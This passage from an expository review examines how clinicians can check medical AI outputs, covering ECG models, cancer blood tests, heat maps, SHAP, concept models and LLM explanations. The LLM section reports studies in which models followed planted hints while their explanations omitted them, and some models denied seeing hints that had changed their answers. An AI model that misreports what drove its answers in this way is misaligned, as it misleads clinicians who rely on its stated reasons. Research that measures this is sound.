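Suppose the hospital had scanned only the 339 patients with a positive result. It would have found 84 cases and correctly concluded that a positive result is right 25% of the time. But every case it knew about would have had a positive result, so the model's sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%. The true figure was 84 out of 99, or 85%.

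Scanning a random sample of the negatives can correct this. If the hospital also scanned one in five of them, it would expect to find three of the 15 missed cases among about 134 patients. Counting only these three as missed gives a sensitivity of 84/87, or 97%, which is still too high. But each represents five patients, so multiplying by five gives 15 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 85%. With so few cases, a hospital could by chance find one or six instead of three and get a very different estimate. The sample also has to be random. If doctors scan only the negatives who are short of breath, they will find more cases than in a random fifth, and multiplying by five will overestimate the number missed.

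Judging by EAGLE's figures, the hidden cases are probably not rare. The AI flagged about 6% of patients in the group with AI results, and 19.5% of those flagged received a new diagnosis, or about 1.2% of the group. Across the whole group, 2.1% received a new diagnosis, so roughly two in five new diagnoses were in patients with a negative report, whose clinicians had ordered an echocardiogram for some other reason. About five in six patients with a negative report had no echocardiogram, so nobody knows how many of them had a low ejection fraction.

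A negative report could also do harm if it led a clinician not to order a scan the patient needed. The Taiwanese trial showed no sign of this. Among patients the model had not flagged, new diagnoses were slightly more common with the AI, though the estimate is very uncertain.

Some patients get no usable result. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test of a model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration on 16,000 ECGs from four American health systems. The model could not use 2,040 of them. Its sensitivity was 84.5% on the rest, but 76.5% when the researchers took the unusable ECGs into account.

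### When the second test disagrees

Of the 1,007 London patients, 832 had an ejection fraction of at least 50% on the echocardiogram, but the AI result was positive for 206 of them. Within two years, 42 of these 206 patients (20.4%) had died, compared with 60 of the 626 (9.6%) whose AI result was negative. After Alrumayh and colleagues adjusted for age, kidney disease and other differences, the death rate was still 1.59 times as high in the AI-positive group (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.42).

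One possible explanation is that the model detects a weakening heart before the echocardiogram does. In the study by Attia and colleagues, patients with a positive ECG result and a normal echocardiogram were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later. The model may also react to other illnesses. *Identification and risk stratification of coronary disease by artificial intelligence-enabled ECG* examined a model that screens for calcium in the heart's arteries. A narrowed aortic valve was 11 times as common among the patients it wrongly flagged as among those it correctly cleared.

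The London result is uncertain. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect, and the adjustment may have missed some differences between the patients. The paper also reports no significant difference in deaths among the four cells of the table above, which is hard to reconcile with its main result.

Companies that sell these models have a reason to prefer the first explanation. In MedCity News' *The Real Test for AI Diagnostics Isn’t Performance*, Simos Kedikoglou, the president of the ECG company Anumana, writes that an apparent false positive often turns out to be an early signal. He cites a study of more than 100,000 patients in which people with a positive ECG result and a normal echocardiogram had 65% higher mortality over five years. This may be true, but it changes what the output means, because no scan can prove the model wrong if a normal one is taken as a sign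 that the model detected the disease early. A fair test would state in advance which illness should appear, and by when.

A normal echocardiogram answers the clinician's original question of whether the ejection fraction is low now, but it does not establish that the patient is healthy. It is probably sensible to look for other heart disease and perhaps repeat the scan later, though the trials so far do not show whether this helps.

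### Blood tests for many cancers

The same problem is worse when no single test can confirm the output or rule it out. GRAIL's Galleri test examines chemical marks on fragments of DNA in the blood. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* explains that machine learning then classifies the sample as "cancer signal detected" or not and predicts where in the body the cancer started. The clinician receives a classifier's output that looks like an ordinary laboratory result. To confirm a detected signal, doctors have to search for a tumour, usually starting at the predicted site. If they find nothing, the result may have been a false alarm, or the cancer may be too small to find.

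Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, followed 32,007 North Americans aged 50 or over for a year after the test. The test was positive for 287 people, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 173 of them. The median time to an answer was 37 days for those diagnosed with cancer and 70 days for the others. Nearly half of those with a false positive had an invasive procedure such as a biopsy.

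Even then, the answer was not always final. After a first search found nothing, 63 people had a PET/CT scan, which can show cancer in most of the body. Seven of them turned out to have cancer. Doctors told four others they were clear but diagnosed them with cancer before the year was over.

The largest trial, NHS-Galleri, randomly assigned 142,250 people in England to annual testing for three years or to usual care. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,801 positive results, of which 937 (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 69, but nearly half of the positives were false because only about 1.5% of the tests were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year.

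The trial also shows how much the number of false positives depends on the length of follow-up. In the first round, 303 people had a positive result and no cancer diagnosis within the year. Over the next two rounds, doctors diagnosed cancer in 54 of them (18%), including 44 whose cancer was at a site the first test had predicted. About 3% of all participants received a diagnosis over a similar period. Some of the 54 may have developed a new cancer, but the matching sites suggest that many of the first results had been right. When the first search found nothing, a doctor could not have told the 54 apart from the other 249, who still had no cancer diagnosis by the end of the third round.

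England's cancer registry records diagnoses in everyone, so missed cases could be found without extra scans. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of 2,114 negative tests, and by this count the test detected 31% of cancers. Neal and colleagues explain that its true sensitivity cannot be known, because a cancer diagnosed eleven months after a negative test may have been present at the time or may have developed since. The 31% figure is probably also too high, because doctors search for slow-growing cancers after a positive result, whereas a similar cancer may not be diagnosed within a year of a negative one.

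The test found cancers, but the trial did not show the intended benefit, a reduction in advanced cancers. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared stage III and IV cancers of 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. The tested group had 706 people with such a cancer and the other group had 688, a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). Fewer people in the tested group had stage IV cancer, which has spread furthest (341 against 394), but more had stage III (360 against 287).

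Sasieni and colleagues, whose trial GRAIL funded, suggest that testing may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. They cannot yet rule out that some of the additional early cancers would never have caused harm, and they plan to analyse deaths three and six years after the last visits. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, reports that an editorial published with the trial judged the test not ready for population-wide screening. In November 2026 the British government announced another trial of blood tests for cancer, with tens of thousands of patients (Department of Health and Social Care, *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*, 2026).

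## Showing which features of the input mattered

For many outputs there is no second test, or the clinician has to decide before the result arrives. Developers therefore often display which features of the input influenced the output, such as a region of a scan or an abnormal laboratory value. They hope that clinicians will notice when an AI system has relied on something irrelevant. Fok and Weld doubted that such displays expose many errors, and most experiments with clinicians support their doubt, though some designs have done better than others.

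### Heat maps over an image

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI image readings. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, a method of drawing heat maps. For a chest X-ray and a diagnosis of pneumonia, it works like this:

1. The AI's neural network converts the X-ray into several hundred small grids, often of seven by seven cells. Each grid records where one pattern occurs, such as white haze or metal wires.
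2. The software calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average over the grid's cells is the grid's weight.
3. For each cell, the software multiplies the value in every grid by that grid's weight and adds the results. It sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result over the X-ray and colours the highest totals red.

Suppose the "haze" grid has a weight of 0.5 and the "wires" grid a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the right lung, haze has a value of 4 and wires 0, so the total is 2 and the cell turns red. Over the breastbone, haze has a value of 1 and wires 5, so the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the cell stays blank.

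The map is coarse. If the X-ray shows 35 cm of the patient, each of the seven columns covers 5 cm, which is enough to indicate part of a lung but not to outline a small nodule. The map also doesn't show which pattern raised the score. A red patch over the lower right lung is consistent with pneumonia, fluid or a tumour, but a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably take it as confirmation.

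In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants, who all worked in American hospitals, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps.

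The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is compatible with a benefit of up to 7.2 points, but even that would leave more than a third of the loss. The explanations did reveal the biased models' use of irrelevant information, as Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* notes, but clinicians mostly did not use this clue. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

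Other careful experiments found little benefit even when nobody had sabotaged the model. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with a heat map as well. When the heat map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received AI readings with Grad-CAM maps during their ordinary work and did not change their diagnoses.

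Clinicians still often like explanations. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies formally tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs; two found a benefit and two found harm. Most of the review's 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, so these counts are a rough guide.

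### Contributions to a risk score

For a risk score based on laboratory values, the equivalent of a heat map is a list of how much each value contributed. The usual method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the laboratory values, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

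Suppose a sepsis model uses only the white cell count and lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. To estimate what the model would predict from lactate alone, the software keeps the patient's lactate, fills in white cell counts from other patients and averages the predicted risks.

| Patient's own values that the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 22% |
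| White cell count only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

If lactate comes first, it adds 12 points (from 10% to 22%). If it comes second, it adds 16 (from 14% to 30%). Its contribution is the average, 14 points. In the same way, the white cell count adds 4 or 8 points, for an average of 6. The contributions always add up to the patient's risk:

10 + 14 + 6 = 30

With three values there are six possible orders, and with 20 values more than two quintillion, so in practice the software takes shortcuts.

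The sum is exact, but a contribution of 14 points does not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would lower the risk by 14 points. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, stress that SHAP reveals patterns in the data, not causes, and that it can mislead when features are closely related. Filling in values from other patients can then create implausible patients, such as one whose kidneys are failing by one blood test and healthy by another.

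Brankovic and colleagues tested explanations of models from two Australian hospitals, including models that predicted whether an adult on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. In 37% of the correct predictions by one of these models, SHAP ranked an administrative feature, such as length of stay, as the main contributor. That may describe the model accurately, but it doesn't identify a problem a nurse can treat.

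They also compared SHAP with another explanation method, and compared explanations across types of model. For predictions of deterioration, the explanations agreed on the most important feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. For predictions of whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days, they agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways and two methods can define "contribution" differently. But a clinician usually sees only one list and cannot tell how much of it would stay the same under another method.

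### Faithful explanations and familiar ones

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it describes what produced the output. One way to test it is to remove the features that the explanation presents as important and see whether the output changes. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies this test to a model that diagnoses from named findings in an image. The researchers deleted the findings that the model had detected most confidently. The more they deleted, the worse the diagnoses became, so the model relied on those findings.

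In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) propose a test that gives an explanation a single score for faithfulness to the model. Many explanations amount to a simple rule that imitates the complex model on cases similar to the one being explained. The test makes many slightly altered versions of the input and counts how often the rule and the model give the same answer. If they agree on 95 of 100 altered X-rays, the score is 0.95.

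Han and colleagues then tested whether such a score matters to doctors. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students four chest X-rays, each analyzed by a supposedly different model that was 97% accurate. Every X-ray came with a heat map and a faithfulness score. The heat map marked either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very high or very low. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

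Among the doctors who had diagnosed all four X-rays correctly, a heat map in the right place raised the rating by 1.8 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.1 when it was low. A high faithfulness score raised the rating by 0.8 points when the heat map was in the right place and by 0.1 when it was in the wrong place, and neither increase was statistically significant. These doctors' trust therefore depended much more on whether an explanation matched their own knowledge than on whether it was faithful. Students behaved the same way after learning to tell male from female butterflies, so the cause seems to be expertise in general rather than medical training.

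Han and colleagues call this a bias. The doctors were asked whether to recommend the model, and an unfaithful heat map is no evidence about that, whichever area it marks. Their habit would be reasonable if they were deciding whether the patient has pneumonia, because they can inspect the marked area themselves. The experiment was artificial, since the researchers drew the heat maps by hand and made up the faithfulness scores. In practice, clinicians rarely see such scores, so they have little to judge an explanation by except whether it looks familiar.

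Clinicians judged a working system in much the same way. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists, nurses and trainees in China. Their system, AICare, estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of premature birth for a woman expecting twins or more. It plots the risk at every visit beside a list of the patient's results, each with a percentage weight. Clinicians can click on a result to lay its history over the risk curve, or point at a date to see the values from that visit.

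Senior clinicians used these views to test the system. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior ones inspected points on the curve about three and a half times as often as the three junior ones. Some lost trust when a weight made no sense to them. A chief physician objected to the high rank of cystatin C, a protein that laboratories use to estimate kidney function, and a senior nurse suspected that the model overrated uric acid. The system's written summary listed digestive disease as a risk although the patient's value for it was zero, and another chief physician who saw this said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

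The digestive disease was plainly an error, and the display exposed it. The other two objections are harder to judge. AICare's weights set how strongly each result enters the network's calculation, but a result with a large weight may still hardly change the risk. The doctors may have caught a fault in the model, or they may have rejected a real pattern because it was unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the predictions with strange weights were wrong more often. One physician, however, said that an unexpected emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had prompted new ideas.

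With AICare, clinicians' confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight participants. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but that could easily be chance. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors. Each junior assessed five patients with AICare and five without it, so the fall amounts to two patients. That is too small to prove harm, but it is a reason to test such systems separately on beginners.

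### Similar past cases

A system can also show the clinician images from other patients. Typically, the software converts each image into a list of numbers and searches an archive for the cases with the closest numbers. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a simpler version for chest X-rays. When the AI suggests a diagnosis, the screen also shows four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The physician then compares them with the patient's X-ray.

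Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. The AI's suggestion was right for two-thirds of the X-rays. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

| What the physician saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% |

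Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the confirmed cases, but that figure covers only the images on which the AI was right. Across all images, accuracy was about 55% with the confirmed cases, compared with 52% with the AI diagnosis, with or without a heat map, and 38% without AI. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so the small advantage of the confirmed cases may be due to chance.

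When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians did no better than without AI, whichever display they saw. These images were evidently hard, since physicians who saw no suggestion were right on only 24% of them. The design may also be at fault, because four examples of the suggested disease help a physician recognise it but do not show what the other 13 options look like. As in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, the physician has evidence for one answer and none about the others.

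Some small studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review showed clinicians past cases or contrasting evidence, which require more comparison. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right. These were the only studies in the review that both formally tested protection against wrong outputs and found a benefit.

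### Models that show their evidence by design

Grad-CAM and SHAP are applied to a finished model, so their explanations may not be faithful to how it reached its answer. Developers can avoid this problem by building a model that calculates its answer from the evidence it shows. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that IDx-DR also screens for. Their model separately scores small overlapping squares of a retinal photograph for signs of disease, then averages the scores to reach its answer. Training pushes most scores towards zero, so only a few squares affect the answer. The screen shows up to 12 boxes around the squares with the highest scores.

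On photographs from the same source as the training images, 94% of the boxes contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for boxes from a conventional network and a standard heat-map method. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom had co-written the study, then graded 60 photographs with each display. The photographs were split equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease, and the model was right on 75% of them.

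| | No AI | AI answer | AI answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer, and the further gain from the boxes could be due to chance, even for mild disease. The boxes did clearly make readers faster. Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant harm when the model was wrong, but with only six readers and 15 such photographs per display, they could easily have missed it.

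The model's mistakes bear out Fok and Weld's warning that an AI can reach a wrong answer from sensible features. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs in which the model had reported disease with high confidence but the reference standard had none. The boxes faithfully showed what the model had relied on, and they typically contained real signs of diabetic damage, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

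A *concept bottleneck model* gives the clinician more to check. It first predicts findings that the clinician knows and then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. Suppose a model for lung nodules adds up its evidence for cancer as follows, where each finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = −2 + 3 × (spiky edge) + 1 × (uneven density) − 2 × (calcium)

If the model detects only uneven density, the score is −1. The standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a 27% probability of cancer. A radiologist who sees a spiky edge can switch that finding on, which adds 3 points and raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. The radiologist can check each finding in the image, much as an endoscopist can check whether a box surrounds a polyp. But nobody can tell from one scan whether a spiky edge should add 3 points or 2.

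Researchers have mostly simulated the corrections. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a computer replaced every wrong finding with the right one. This raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcium deposits in the breast and 0.011 for breast masses. A real radiologist would also have to work out which findings were wrong. Partial corrections can do harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses whether a brain tumour is responding to treatment. When researchers corrected more than two findings in random order, the model did worse than with no corrections. The findings depend on one another, so correcting a tumour's size but not its percentage change leaves the model with contradictory information.

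Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models on 705 members of the public in two studies. In the first, people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its findings, whether or not they could correct those findings. The findings helped most when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. From this study and the second, which used pictures of two similar sparrows, the researchers conclude that these models help when the task seems difficult, the findings are easy to recognise and people actively use the controls. All three conditions may hold for radiologists reading some scans, but findings such as "uneven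 density" can be matters of opinion.

The evidence from clinicians is limited but somewhat encouraging. In studies that Ud Din and colleagues compare, ten radiologists rated heat maps of the prostate poorly, while seven others scored prostate scans more accurately with an interactive system based on findings. In a study of six clinicians, however, explanations based on findings and typical examples also raised confidence in wrong predictions.

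### Finding concepts inside an existing model

A concept bottleneck model usually needs experts to label findings in its training images. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable concepts in an existing model without such labels. An image model typically converts a scan into a list of around a thousand numbers, most of which combine information about several features of the image. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to convert this list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstruct the original list from it. Because only a few entries are nonzero for each image, each entry tends to represent something more specific. Researchers then collect the images with the highest values for an entry and look for what they have in common.

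In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two image models, DINOv3 and BiomedParse, using 909,873 slices from CT and magnetic resonance scans. For DINOv3, the new list had 8,192 entries, of which about 40 were active in an average image. The medical AI model MedGemma wrote a description of each of the 100 clearest entries for each image model. A second copy of MedGemma then saw the same images and had to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's entries and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

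These entries are not yet much use to a clinician who doubts a diagnosis. They describe the type of scan, the viewing angle, the body part and the patient's age or sex, and the collection of scans left out disease. Two copies of the same AI model may also share the same misunderstandings. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) likewise relied on MedGemma to name the entries they found in a model trained on chest X-rays. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. Clinicians would have to confirm that the names are right, and then show that seeing them helps to catch a wrong diagnosis.

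## Written reasons from language models

LLMs can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which clinicians can read without learning to interpret a heat map. For example, an LLM might write that a potassium result of 6.5 is probably false because the haemolysis index is high and the patient's ECG is normal. But these reasons may not describe how the LLM reached its answer, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they help readers catch mistakes.

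### How a model writes its reasons

An LLM writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates from all the text so far what is likely to come next, and adds one of the likely options. It keeps no separate record of why it gave an answer, so when someone asks for its reasons, it only writes more text in the same way.

If a model writes its answer, such as a diagnosis, before its reasons, those reasons cannot have influenced the answer. The model is likely to continue with reasons that support the answer already in the text, whether or not it is right.

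Developers can instead have the model write its reasons before the answer, as a *chain of thought*. The model then calculates the answer partly from those reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that these steps help make answers more accurate. But the answer can also depend on something in the question that the reasons never mention. Lack and colleagues add that users often see only a summary of the steps, which a smaller model may have written.

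### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. One test added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option for 74% to 85% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but the other two models' explanations almost never did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answers.

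Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may know it. But an explanation that lists symptoms and omits the hint is unfaithful. Similarly, if a hospital referral letter mentions suspected pneumonia, an LLM might agree for that reason but cite only the X-ray. The clinician would take this for an independent second opinion, though it partly repeats the referrer's. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, so their figures do not show how often this happens.

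Afolabi and colleagues also tested faithfulness by blacking out, one at a time, the passages that the models had quoted from the question to support each step of their reasoning. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models often justify their answers after the fact.

A model may use a stated reason and still give the same answer when that reason is removed. One question used by Afolabi and colleagues describes a baby boy with repeated infections, silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large bubbles, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A model that cites the silver hair may well have used it, but the other findings still point to the same diagnosis without it. They acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations.

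Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time. By their figures, rewording the questions without changing their content also changed about 22% of the answers, so the changes after removal may mostly reflect unstable answers.

Instability could also explain why removals changed the answer more often when it was wrong (40%) than when it was right (21%). A model is probably less certain when it is wrong, so almost any edit can change its answer. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because models reach right answers through shortcuts.

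When Bolla and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times, the answers mostly agreed, but the lists of concepts it cited in its reasons overlapped by only 3% to 14%, depending on the model. Some of the difference may be wording, but a clinician who asks again may get the same diagnosis with different reasons.

### An account of the model or an argument about the patient

Faithfulness matters when clinicians use the reasons to judge the model. Suppose an LLM's answer calls the potassium of 6.5 false and gives the haemolysis index as the reason. A hospital might conclude that the LLM will also recognise the next haemolysed sample, but this follows only if the index influenced the answer.

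For the current patient, the clinician can treat the same sentence as an argument and check it by looking up the haemolysis index and the ECG. The argument can be sound however the LLM arrived at it, just as a path through Fok and Weld's maze can be correct however it was found. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not produce it.

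Seeing a finding is easier than judging how strongly it supports a diagnosis. Anyone can see whether a mole has an uneven outline, but it takes training to know how many harmless moles also have one.

### Skin photographs: lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared written reasons with other displays in two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. The AI was right on 83% of the photographs shown to lay people and about 79% of those shown to physicians.

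All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM from 2023 that can process images. A separate model made the predictions, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain them, whether they were right or wrong. Its reasons were therefore not a record of how the diagnosis was made, so the experiments mainly tested them as arguments for it.

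The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points. Without AI, they were right 69.7% of the time.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
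| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Lay people were still most accurate overall with the reasons, because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, the reasons would lower overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure of harm here, because it counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm.

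The reasons seldom contained invented signs and more often cited criteria for melanoma that were only partly present or hard to judge from the photograph. For one harmless but unusual mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. A lay person who looks for asymmetry may find some and feel they have checked the diagnosis. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

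Physicians gained most from the prediction alone, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points. Written reasons helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). Physicians who saw the reasons were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which may be another benefit of the reasons. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

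Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians were resilient is too strong, because without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and accuracy that low can't fall much further. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is following the AI, but their accuracy doesn't change.

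The researchers also counted participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among 320 medical students than among the physicians. The task was so hard that this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. If the images the AI got wrong were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI entirely would miss two in a row 78% of the time (0.885²) and be counted as deferential.

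Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction before or after making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. Each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to about four people.

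### Radiologists and three kinds of answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasons helped physicians. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis.

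Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those given the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those given the list. The advantages over the short answer and the list were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences between the radiologists.

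The requested format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Match when GPT-4 was right and its reasons were sound | Match when GPT-4 was right but its reasons were faulty | Match when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90% | 81% | 31% |
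| List (first diagnosis) | 65% | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91% | 94% | 30% |

GPT-4 diagnosed one more case correctly with step-by-step reasons than with the short answer. That case alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points of improvement in the radiologists' accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasons in a model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. But they found no significant advantage when they compared only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where support mattered most.

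The table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasons help physicians to recognise errors. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were faulty than when the steps were sound, which would be unexpected if the radiologists were checking them.

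The steps do look safer than the list. When the list's first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists still accepted the diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. This counts against Fok and Weld's conjecture that showing the evidence for every alternative would help, but does not refute it, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and its justifications for the alternatives were brief.

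### Students who could not judge the reasons

Teng and colleagues ran a trial with readers who knew very little about the subject. The 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main hospital training, answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one (figures from Solan, 2026, in *Study*).

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
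|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Without help, the students were probably guessing. If the questions had five options, as such questions often do, guessing would get 20% of them right, and each wrong option would receive a quarter of the wrong answers.

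Students who saw misleading explanations chose the option the explanations promoted on about 64% of the questions (0.91 × 0.70). It is therefore strange that correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that learners gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. That might explain poor results on a later test, but hardly on the question the student has just read about. The correct explanations may also have pointed less clearly to one option.

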